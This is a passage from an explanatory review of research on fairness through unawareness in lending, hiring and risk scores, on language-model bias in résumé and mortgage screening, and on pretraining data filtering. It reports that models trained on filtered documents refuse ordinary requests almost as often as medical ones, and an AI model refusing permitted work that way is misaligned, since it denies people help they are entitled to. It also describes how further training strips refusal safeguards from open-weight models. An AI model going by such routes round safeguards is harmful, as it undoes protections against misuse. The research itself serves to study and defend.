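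Their practical example is a system that Austria's employment service designed to decide who gets job training. It was to offer training only to people at medium risk of long-term unemployment, which excluded the high-risk "group C". The model subtracted points for being a woman, and subtracted more for care obligations from women but not from men. It put 5 percent of women and 3 percent of men in group C. Defenders replied that the model reflected people's real chances on the labour market. After much controversy, the service has not put the system into use.

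Höltgen and Oliver did not have the Austrian data, so they built an approximation with records of 69,372 people in Switzerland. Their models put someone in group C if the person had less than a 25 percent chance of being employed for at least six of the next 24 months.

| Model | Men in group C | Women in group C | Gap | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, aware | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 | 0.680 |
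| Logistic regression, blind | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.2 | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees, aware | 3.9% | 8.3% | 4.4 | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees, blind | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6 | 0.697 |

The blind models ranked people almost as well as the aware ones and treated women and men more alike. But a blind model can match an aware one in overall accuracy and still be less accurate for some groups. In Coots and colleagues' audit, adding race and gender raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, yet it corrected errors that had affected what women and black borrowers paid. The Swiss blind models could have made similar errors. If women in the data really were less likely to find work than men with the same records, the blind models overestimated the women's chances. Whether that harmed them depends on who benefits most from job training, which the Austrian designers assumed without testing.

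### When the recorded outcome is wrong

The models in the loan studies predict repayment, which is close to what a lender cares about. Many other models have to predict a substitute. Courts, for example, want to know who will commit another crime, but their data show only who was arrested or convicted. The gap between what a model learns to predict and what its users care about is called label bias. If the gap is systematic, more information can make the model worse.

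Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, give a rule for when to leave a feature out of a model. The model will predict the true outcome better without the feature if, among people who are alike on all the model's other features, it is positively correlated with the recorded outcome and negatively correlated with the true one, or the reverse. They prove this for models whose predictions are linear in the feature.

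The main example is neighbourhood. Suppose police make an arrest for one in five offences in one neighbourhood and one in ten in another, but people in both commit 8 offences a year on average. Two people, one from each neighbourhood, were both arrested once last year. The one from the heavily policed neighbourhood probably committed fewer offences. Suppose also that each person's level of offending next year will be halfway between their own past level and the average.

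| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrests last year | 1 | 1 |
| Likely offences last year | 5 | 10 |
| Expected offences next year | 6.5 | 9 |
| Expected arrests next year | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Of two people with the same arrest record, the one who lives in the heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be arrested in future but less likely to offend. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood therefore gives the higher score to the person less likely to offend. A model without neighbourhood gives both people the same score, which is closer to the truth.

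The rule is hard to apply because nobody can observe the correlation with true offending. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried it on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, they had to simulate who would really reoffend. Leaving out location improved the predictions if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, but including it was better if they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. If the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random error, more information generally helps.

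Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also studied a case with better data. Some US health systems use predicted medical costs to choose patients for extra care, although the aim is to find the sickest. White patients tend to have higher costs than equally sick black patients because they have better access to care. The researchers trained two models to predict future costs, one on current health, past costs, age, sex and race, and the other on current health alone. The model trained on health alone found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more black patients, however many places were available. Since it left out past costs, age and sex as well as race, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from leaving out race.

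The same reasoning applies to a protected attribute. If women are as able as men but old grades understate women's ability, gender helps predict the old grades but not ability. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' more general theorem covers this case too and supports leaving gender out. Leaving it out doesn't remove bias that enters through proxies.

### Using the attribute in training but not in decisions

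Many researchers and some laws favour a compromise in which developers use the protected attribute to build or check a model, but the model doesn't receive it when it scores an applicant.

One method is to rebalance the training data. In the loan example, if the lender gives women and men equal weight, the estimated risk for people with three years of experience falls from 10.8 to 9 percent, and the lender approves them all. Creditworthy women get loans, but so do men with a 12 percent risk, which costs the lender money. Kelley and colleagues found that rebalancing reduced discrimination, with varying losses of accuracy and profit. So did using gender only to choose the model's general settings, such as how many variables it has.

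Using each applicant's predicted gender in place of their actual gender reduced discrimination by almost 70 percent and raised profit by 0.15 percent. The predictions, based on other data, were up to 91 percent accurate. But this method deliberately infers gender from proxies, so it in effect uses the protected attribute.

A model can do the same thing without anyone planning it. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, trained neural networks to recognise traits, such as smiling, in photographs of faces. The networks received only the photograph as input. During training, each network was penalised for giving positive predictions to two groups at different rates. For each of 72 pairs of a predicted trait and a protected one, they trained networks with twelve strengths of penalty, then measured how accurately a simple classifier could recover the protected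 trait from each network's last layer.

Penalizing the networks for treating groups unequally made them encode group membership more clearly. In 71 of the 72 pairs, the classifier tended to recover group membership more accurately as the penalty grew stronger, and in 62 the relationship was statistically significant. In one case, its accuracy at recovering sex rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98 percent.

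Zachary Lipton and colleagues had given a mathematical reason to expect this. They proved that the most accurate way to limit a gap in positive predictions is to use a different cutoff for each group, which a network can do only if it separates the groups. To test this explanation, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that explicitly predicted sex and adjusted its decisions based on that prediction. On some tasks, its decisions closely matched those of the penalised networks. Lohaus and colleagues could also identify people whom a penalised network had rejected but would have accepted if they had appeared to be of the other sex.

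Sex is easy to see in a photograph, so the effect may be weaker in loan or job data. Other methods try to erase all group information from a network. Lohaus and colleagues expect these to behave differently, but note that they are usually less accurate. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (2024) found that erasing the information may not make a classifier fairer, partly because combinations of other features can replace it and partly because useful related features are erased too.

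Auditing is the least controversial use of the protected attribute. Coots and colleagues' profit comparison requires only repayment records and estimates of each borrower's group, and it leaves the lender's model unchanged. But if an audit shows that a model that doesn't use gender overcharges women, the most direct correction is to add gender, which brings back the question of whether the model should use it.

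### What the law permits

US lenders may not use race or sex to decide who gets a loan or what it costs, and outside mortgage lending they generally may not collect this information. Until 2026 this put a lender like the one Coots and colleagues audited in a difficult position. Charging women too much for their level of risk could count as disparate impact, but correcting it by adding gender to the model would be disparate treatment.

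The CFPB's April 2026 rule, which took effect on July 21, largely removes the first risk, liability for disparate impact, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and keeps the second. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a law firm's summary, the agency had not in nearly 50 years denied that the Act covers disparate impact, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. The agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervising lenders, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may still disagree with the agency's reading. The rule doesn't amend the Fair Housing Act, which courts have read to cover disparate impact in housing loans.

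The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which let lenders offer credit specifically to disadvantaged groups. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer law centre NCLC, concludes that for-profit lenders have practically lost this option. Kelley and colleagues present their methods as legal, but predicting applicants' gender to correct their scores also looks legally risky in the United States, because the rule still forbids the deliberate use of proxies.

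A 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids different cutoff scores on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to help a disadvantaged group. Lohaus and colleagues argue that networks like theirs would probably break US law in many settings, because the networks in effect apply different cutoffs to different groups.

EU law allows more to be done to correct indirect discrimination, the EU counterpart to disparate impact. According to INSEAD Knowledge, lenders may collect applicants' gender and use it to rebalance their data or check their models, but may not use it as an input to the models that decide individual loans.

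### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about the quality of the labels. Supporters of including the attribute tend to study loans, where the lender eventually learns whether each borrower repaid. Supporters of leaving it out often point to arrests, medical costs or employment, where the record may reflect how police, hospitals or employers treated people. Both can be right about their own cases. A developer who doesn't know where the labels came from can't settle the question by measuring accuracy, because accuracy is measured against those same labels.

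Even with perfect labels, people disagree about how to measure fairness. Höltgen and Oliver want similar shares of each group to get a positive decision, as long as accuracy barely drops. Coots and colleagues want people with the same risk to get the same price. Liang and colleagues compare error rates. Adding race to the lender's model makes it fairer by Coots and colleagues' measure, but probably less fair by Höltgen and Oliver's, because approvals for black applicants fall by 3 points.

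The remaining dispute is over which alternative model to compare against. Höltgen and Oliver compare a model that uses the protected attribute with the same model without it, and deliberately leave out methods that adjust cutoffs or otherwise aim at fairness. Liang and colleagues assume a regulator who can alter the inputs differently for each group, which a real regulator may not be allowed to do. Others want companies to search through many equally accurate models for the one with the smallest gap between groups. According to *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), the main objection to requiring this is that the search might never end, because a little more searching could always turn up a better model.

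## Can a language model tell who an applicant is after the name is removed?

A language model can often infer an applicant's background without the name if the application mentions hobbies, community work or languages. There is much less evidence that this guess changes how the model scores the applicant. In several experiments from 2026, models that could infer an applicant's background, or could see a name, treated equally qualified people almost equally. Models sorted people by group far more strongly in an experiment where they had no information about applicants except their group and learned from the results of their own choices.

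A model may be able to work out who an applicant is when a researcher asks it to. It may also represent that information internally when nobody asks, and the information may or may not affect its decision. Each of these needs its own test, because a model that can identify an applicant's ethnicity may still score the résumé without using it.

Personal information is harder to remove from text than from a table. A developer can delete a table's column for sex, but a résumé carries the same information in the applicant's school, scholarship, sports club, second language and writing style. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) add clues that few people would think to remove. First-person pronouns are more common among people of lower social status, and languages such as Spanish and German mark gender in many nouns. A dialect can reveal where someone grew up.

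Removing these clues can damage the text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Without Portugal, the sentence no longer explains why the trip was easy, and the reader loses the hint that she went to Brazil. In a job application, the clue may also be a qualification, as when a clinic with many Vietnamese patients wants to hire someone who speaks Vietnamese.

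Language models are also trained on enough text to detect clues that a recruiter might miss, such as the name of a regional festival. Similarly, a statistical model picked up more from the redacted police reports than a person did.

### Hobbies and community work in Sydney résumés

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. The versions differed only in a section on community involvement, activities and interests. One version had no cultural cues. The other 30 suggested that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. Each group had two versions with explicit cues, two with community-related cues and two with subtle cues.

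Every résumé listed English as the only language. An earlier study by Bryan Tan and colleagues had traced most of the leaked information in anonymised résumés to the languages applicants declared. An employer can easily delete a languages field, so Chen and Xiao wanted to know how much the rest of the text reveals.

The researchers showed each résumé to nine open-weight models and asked for the applicant's background, allowing "can't tell" as an answer. On average, the models named the intended group 76 percent of the time. With explicit cues, every model was right every time. With subtle cues, the best model was right 69 percent of the time and the worst only 9 percent, below the 20 percent expected from picking one of the five groups at random. A test with only explicit cues would have missed this difference between the models.

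Chen and Xiao then gave the models a job description and asked them to score each résumé from 0 to 100. The average difference in score between minority applicants and otherwise identical Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points. The models could usually infer an applicant's background, but on average across the models, it hardly affected the scores.

This is reassuring, with two reservations. First, the figure measures an effect shared by all the models, but the order in which each model ranked the five groups varied unpredictably. An employer normally uses one model, so a bias that averages out over nine could still matter. Second, the applicants met every mandatory requirement and most of the desirable ones, and most of the models shortlisted all of them. A small bias would do more harm to applicants close to the cutoff, and this experiment had few of those.

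### Clues that the model writes itself

In the Sydney study, the clues came from what applicants chose to say about themselves. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model can also add clues when it writes the résumé.

They took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company and paired each with 40 names, split evenly between male and female and between German and Turkish. Language models then wrote a German résumé for each of the 1,200 combinations. The profiles contained no gender or ethnicity, so any such information in the résumés had to come from the name.

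Leininger and colleagues then anonymised the résumés by deleting the names and contact details and replacing feminine job titles with a standard form, so that *Beraterin*, a female consultant, became *Berater*. They trained a simple classifier to guess from the remaining words what kind of name the writing model had received. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model that wrote the résumés | Gender guessed correctly | Ethnicity guessed correctly |
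| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

The most reliable clue was the word for a specialist. All three models used the gender-neutral *Fachkraft* more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used the gendered alternative, and Gemini more often used *Profi* ("professional"). The anonymisation rules merged the male and female forms, *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau*, into one word but did not change *Fachkraft*, so the choice between *Fachkraft* and the merged word still indicated the applicant's gender.

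A recruiter would probably never notice this pattern. It is also easy to fix by leaving the name out when asking a model to write a résumé. That matters for applicants as well as employers, because many people now write their applications with the help of AI.

Unlike Chen and Xiao, Leininger and colleagues did not test whether the leak changed anyone's score. They used a classifier trained to find gender, so its accuracy measures how much information about gender the words contained, not whether a screening model would pick it up unprompted. They do cite Tan's study as evidence that cultural markers in anonymised résumés can lead language models to treat applicants unequally. The near-zero effect on scores in Sydney may therefore not hold for other models and applicants.

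### Equal decisions on mortgages

A model given an applicant's name can also internally represent the race the name suggests without this changing its decision. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) studies this in mortgage applications.

In one experiment, Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters, assessed 1,500 pairs of loan applications. The two applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan and location, but one had a name common among black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. The model approved 27.27 percent of the applications with white names and 27.13 percent of those with black names. It decided differently on the two applications in only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the black name in 10.

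Tripathy and Buckmann then examined how Gemma 3 processes the applications. The model has 48 successive layers, each of which turns the text into a long list of numbers. At each layer, they subtracted the numbers for the white-name application from those for its black-name twin and averaged the differences over all the pairs. The size of the average difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Even at its peak, it was about 1 percent of the size of the numbers themselves.

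To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers added it back into the model's calculations at up to 40 times its normal strength. When they pushed 32 approved white-name applications towards the black-name pattern in the middle layers, nearly all the approvals became denials. But pushing denied black-name applications towards the white-name pattern rarely produced an approval.

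So the model represents something connected with race, and a strong enough push along that direction changes its decisions. It is less clear what this means for ordinary use, because multiplying a difference of about 1 percent by 40 creates a large disturbance, and nothing like it occurs when the model reads a normal application. As a check, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group, which had much less effect. However, the differences within a group were also much smaller, so the same multiple gave a weaker push. The check therefore does not fully separate the effect of race from the effect of the push's size.

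The results also varied between models. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 treated the two sets of names equally and showed a similar growing internal difference between them. But in Qwen the push worked best on applications with black names, the reverse of the result in Gemma, and in Llama it didn't reliably change decisions. If all three models had learned the same prejudice and were suppressing it, we would expect the push to have a similar effect in each.

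Still, the internal difference is a reason for caution. An earlier study, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), likewise found that models can pass explicit tests of bias and still associate groups with stereotypes. A lender that tests only one version of its instructions learns only how the model behaves with those instructions. If the model still holds information about race, it could use that information when the task changes.

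### Choosing between two people

Small preferences show up more clearly when a model has to choose between two applicants. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to make such choices in scenarios that included promotions, university admissions and mortgages. The two candidates had different documents, so Rozado presented each pair twice and swapped the gender or ethnicity labels the second time. Any overall preference for one group therefore had to come from the labels.

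When candidates had both a stated ethnicity and a matching name, the models chose white candidates slightly less often than others. The difference was tiny, at 0.035 on a scale where 0 means ethnicity and selection are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. When Rozado removed the stated ethnicity but kept the names, the difference disappeared.

The results for gender were different. The models chose women 56.4 percent of the time when gender was stated and the name matched it. They still chose women 54.1 percent of the time when gender was not stated, probably because most first names indicate gender. For decisions that harm the person chosen, such as layoffs and evictions, they chose women 48.7 percent of the time.

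Removing an explicit label can therefore work even if proxies for it remain, at least when the original effect is very small. The models may have responded to ethnicity mainly because the form stated it explicitly. Hiding the names too would probably have reduced the remaining preference for women, just as anonymous applications removed women's advantage in the experiment with postdoctoral jobs in economics.

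The order of the candidates mattered slightly more than their gender. In the favourable scenarios, the models chose the first candidate 57.2 percent of the time. Chen and Xiao also found a strong preference for the first candidate. When they made their models choose between two résumés without allowing ties, minority applicants won 39 times for every 100 wins by Anglo applicants. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94 percent of comparisons, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

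Chen and Xiao attribute the figure of 39 to the test's design. They are right that it is weak evidence of how highly the models rate each applicant. If two résumés seem almost identical, a trivial preference can decide every comparison, so a difference of a tenth of a point could look like a large bias. But an employer with one vacancy and two equal candidates has to choose. If the employer leaves that choice to a model, the way the model breaks ties determines who gets the job. A safer system would let the model report a tie and then choose at random.

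*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that bias against dialects, like bias based on ethnicity and gender, grows when a model compares texts directly. Scoring each application separately avoids much of this problem, but it returns if the employer then ranks applicants by tiny differences in score.

### Learning about groups from a few hires

In all these experiments, the models had a good deal of information about each individual. Statistical discrimination should be strongest when models have almost none. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested that case at Princeton and the University of Chicago in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*.

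They adapted a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city on 40 hires. Each round has one vacancy and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player knows nothing else about the applicants. After each choice, the player learns whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if it did. The player doesn't know that every applicant has the same 90 percent chance of success in every job.

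The jobs fall into four types, represented by lawyers, doctors, childcare aides and janitors. Wu and colleagues measured how strongly players tied groups to job types with a stratification index:

index = 2 − average entropy of each group's jobs

Entropy measures, in bits, how widely a group's hires are spread over the four types. An even spread has an entropy of 2, so the index is 0. The index is 1 if every group works in two types equally often, and 2 if every group works in only one. Choosing at random gives an index of about 0.25, because each group gets only about ten jobs and these rarely divide evenly.

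| Who chose | Stratification index |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each answer | 0.89 |
| Average of leading models | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

People sorted the groups much more than chance would, and nearly all the leading models of 2025 sorted them more than people did. The pattern changed between runs. A model might make Tufas the doctors in one game and the janitors in another, so it was generalising from its first few successes and not from anything the names suggested. Newer and larger models sorted the groups more than older ones. Claude Sonnet 4's index was over eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, although newer models usually do better on standard tests of bias.

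Of the studies here, this is the closest test of statistical discrimination in an AI model. Unlike in the restaurant manager's case, the generalisation was false and the models formed it themselves.

The models lost no points by sorting the groups. Because the groups were equally likely to succeed, every strategy earns about 36 points out of 40 on average. A player who finds that a Tufa makes a good doctor has no reason to try anyone else, so choosing Tufas again doesn't prove that the player thinks they are better doctors. People in the original experiment did come to hold such beliefs, and afterwards rated some groups as warmer or more competent than others. In a real city, the models' choices would have put the groups in different jobs, with or without such beliefs.

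A player has more reason to try other groups when success is rare. When Wu and colleagues lowered the chance of success to 10 percent, the models generally sorted less, and a few sorted no more than random choice would. They then gave GPT-4o, the fairest model in that test, more realistic chances that varied by job from 6 to 87 percent. Its index rose again to between 0.6 and 0.8.

More information about individuals also helped, as the theory of statistical discrimination predicts. In a version of the game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age lowered the index by 0.43 on average, adding education lowered it by 0.59, and adding both lowered it by 0.70. But adding hair colour and tattoo shape, which are almost irrelevant to whether someone will settle well in a city, lowered it by 0.42. Part of the improvement may therefore come from giving the model something other than ethnicity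 to generalise about.

Telling the models to be fair helped only sometimes. The most effective remedy was a measurable goal, a bonus for variety that added a point for the first hire from a group into a type of job, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini spread the groups more evenly than random choice would.

This remedy is incompatible with anonymity, because nobody can pay the bonus without knowing each person's group. It could also lead to worse hires if the groups really differed in some relevant qualification. Hiding the group would stop the sorting in the original game, where the model had no other information about each person. With real applications, a model with a record of its past hires could generalise in the same way about a suburb or a sports club.

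### Can a general-purpose model be unaware?

Anthis and colleagues argue that fairness through unawareness is impossible by design for a general-purpose language model. Such a model learns from a huge quantity of text full of references to sex, race, religion and nationality, and nobody could remove them all and still have a useful model. Outsiders couldn't verify an attempt, because developers publish little about their training data. Users can also ask the model to do almost anything, so no single list of attributes to hide would suit every task.

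The evidence from résumés and mortgages supports much of this. Models inferred people's backgrounds from ordinary prose, and nearly all of Gemma's layers contained information related to race.

Another definition asks only how the model behaves. According to *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a model satisfies fairness through unawareness if its output is the same with and without the reference to a social group:

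output(text) = output(text without the group)

A model can encode a lot of information about race and still pass this test. Gemma nearly passed a similar test, because changing the names altered its decision in only 1.5 percent of the mortgage pairs. The models Rozado tested did worse on gender, because removing the stated gender lowered the share of women they chose by more than two percentage points.

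The behavioural definition is easier to satisfy and to check, but it ignores proxies. A model that marks down everyone who volunteers at a Hindu temple would pass if no applicant states a religion. To catch this, an auditor would have to change the temple as well as the label, as Chen and Xiao did with their cultural cues.

Anthis and colleagues are convincing about general-purpose models, but an employer filling one job can decide what information the model needs and withhold the rest. In the Sydney experiment, deleting the section on activities and interests would have made all the versions of each résumé identical. That would not be enough for real résumés, which also contain clues in their work history and education. But an employer can still test how its chosen model treats a few hundred altered applications, and Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend evaluations designed for particular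 uses.

### What stronger anonymisation costs

Several groups have used language models to remove revealing details from a text while keeping the rest. The two studies below did not use résumés, but both measured what the method hides and what readers lose.

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, present an anonymisation method that keeps the details a writer needs to make a point and removes or generalises others that mainly help a reader guess who the writer is. They tested it on two sets of Reddit-style posts by asking a strong language model to infer eight personal attributes from each post.

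| | First set, before | First set, after | Second set, before | Second set, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All attributes | 65% | 35% | 61% | 41% |
| Gender | 89% | 73% | 94% | 78% |
| Place of birth | 55% | 10% | 33% | 0% |

The rewritten posts scored 0.92 out of 1 on a combined measure of readability, accuracy and similarity to the original. Place of birth was fairly easy to hide, perhaps because it depends on a few specific details, but gender was much harder. For gender, the method removed less than half of the model's advantage over a random guess between two genders, which would be right about half the time.

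Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, studied a more serious risk, that an AI system could identify a particular person. They used 53 interview transcripts from which this was already possible. After standard software removed names and similar details, three AI systems still identified between 26 and 40 of the people interviewed. When the researchers used the best versions of their own method, the systems identified between 0 and 7.

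The stronger protection removed more of what made the interviews useful. Li and colleagues checked whether a reader could still recover the links between a person's background and their answers. Standard redaction preserved about 96 percent of these links, and the best versions of the new method preserved 72 to 76 percent. A third method, which replaced words under a mathematical guarantee of privacy, prevented every identification at its strictest setting but preserved none of the links.

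A researcher who wants to publish interviews may accept losing a quarter of these links, but for an applicant, that quarter could include the experience that would have won them an interview. Hiding an applicant's ethnicity is also a different task from hiding their identity. A text may make someone's gender obvious without identifying them, and an unusual career may identify someone even if the text never suggests their ethnicity.

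Another approach leaves the text alone and changes the model's internal numbers. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, tried this on models that predict how helpful answers are on the website Stack Exchange. They removed the strongest patterns in those numbers that varied with how users described themselves in their profiles. The method used no labels for gender or country. In some cases it narrowed the gaps between groups more than using the labels did, though the predictions could become less accurate.

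This sort of erasure might suit a lender worried about the hidden differences that Tripathy and Buckmann found. But it requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that rent a commercial model don't have. They can still control what they send it. Isley and colleagues' admissions model worked better with a list of relevant measures than with full essays and letters. An employer could likewise ask every applicant the same questions about the skills a job requires, and never send the model the paragraph about hobbies.

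## Can knowledge be kept out of a model by leaving it out of the training data?

Filtering the training data can keep a language model from learning much about a specialised subject, with little loss of its other abilities. Models can sometimes infer a simple fact that none of their training documents states, but rebuilding a technical field is far harder. Filtering is much less effective against people who supply the missing material themselves, in a prompt or through further training.

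### How developers filter

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Pretraining data filtering means removing documents or passages on a subject before this stage. The usual alternative is to change the finished model, for example by training it to refuse dangerous questions. But that leaves most of the knowledge in place, and a fairly small amount of further training can make it accessible again.

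Filtering training data matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and change. The developer can't recall the copies or monitor their use. Some developers of open biology models therefore already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training data of two such models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, leave out many viruses.

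In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a two-stage filter meant to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. They measured this knowledge with a public set of fairly harmless questions. To build the filter, they used a language model to pick out technical terms from papers on these topics. The first stage keeps every document that contains fewer than two of the terms, which is more than 90 percent of all documents. In the second stage, a small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to be about the subject, so a harmless article that uses a few of the terms can still be kept. Building and running the filter added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

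### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of three models answered correctly. Random guessing would score about 25 percent on the first two rows.

| Test | No filter | Word list only | Word list, then classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
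| Filtered subject, options shown together | 43.0 | 35.4 | 35.3 |
| Filtered subject, each answer rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 25.7 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.4 |

The second row is the better measure of knowledge, because a model that sees all the options can often guess from their form. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may remain. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second row. Their general ability barely changed, even though the word list alone removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents.

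O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered model soon after it reached 50 percent on the original questions, so its knowledge was limited. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the same filter would work on a much larger model. Multiple-choice questions also test only factual knowledge, and using facts in a laboratory requires far more than recalling them.

The filtered models resisted learning the subject for up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed material, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid those other safeguards, but the filtered models stayed as ignorant of the subject as before. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, but they think collecting good material, which takes money and expertise, may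 be the harder part for an attacker. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) adds that this resistance may not come from the missing information alone.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by training the models on documents containing false biology. This gave no clear benefit, and the documents often raised scores on the filtered subject. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess.

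### Filtering single words

Filtering training data by whole documents is imprecise. An article about growing vegetables in water may mention in passing that the method avoids salmonella. The filter must then either remove a useful article or keep the sentence about disease.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so as a stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, since a "virus" may infect either people or computers. In one version of the method, the model still processes the medical tokens but is never trained to predict them, while in the other, a blank marker replaces them.

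Filtering tokens damaged the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. The version with blank markers worked best, and its advantage grew with the size of the model. For the largest model, someone training on unfiltered text could reach the same performance on medical writing with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. These ratios compare the computing power needed to predict medical text equally well, so they don't mean that one model knows 7,000 times less than another. The largest models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions after either kind of filtering. When asked open questions, one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

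A model that has never read about a subject might also fail to recognise questions it ought to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with blank markers refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it rarely refused ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the model trained with blank markers succeeded because it only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones.

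Even a small rise in the classifier's error rate made filtering noticeably less effective. A model may learn from the few examples a filter misses. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents. Rathi and Radford warn that larger models might learn a dangerous subject from similarly few examples. In their experiments, filtering worked better as models grew, but they did not test models anywhere near the size of the leading ones.

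### Can a model infer what the filter removed?

Even a perfect filter leaves related facts behind. Out-of-context reasoning is when a model draws conclusions from facts scattered across its training data, without seeing them together in a prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports the best-known experiments on it, which were designed with filtered knowledge in mind.

In one of them, the researchers started with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that had already learned a good deal of geography. They gave code names such as "City 50337" to five places: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They then trained the model further on about 5,000 statements for each place, each giving its distance or direction from a known city. For example, a statement might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as about 16,900 kilometres. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers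 added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures from its earlier training.

The distance from one known city places the unknown city on a large circle. The circles around two known cities usually cross at two points, and a third distance shows which is right. The training data never identified the city and contained no questions about its name, country or food.

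Finally, the researchers asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the distances or letting it reason in writing first. Across the five places, it gave the right name 56 percent of the time. It could also use the answer to choose a typical food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, giving the correct one an average probability of 57 percent.

The other tasks had mixed results. After training on pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden mathematical function, a model could often write down a simple rule such as "add 14", but it did worse on more complicated ones. When the data came from an unnamed mixture of two functions, models did poorly at identifying the pair, though better than chance. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt instead of training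 it on them, which suggests that the inference happened during training.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found that models had almost no ability to infer a new fact by combining facts from their training data. They trained models on facts about invented people, for example that one was born in 2000 and that another was born in the same year, then asked when the second person was born. Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, was right 5 percent of the time, the same as guessing among the 20 possible years. Putting the two facts next to each other in the training text hardly helped. When both facts were in the prompt, the model was always right.

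Differences between the experiments help reconcile these findings. The model had already learned about the coded city, and thousands of statements gave clues to its identity. Hu and colleagues tested whether a model could link two particular facts about people who were new to it, so if it failed to recall either fact, it had no other way to make the link. They also used weaker models.

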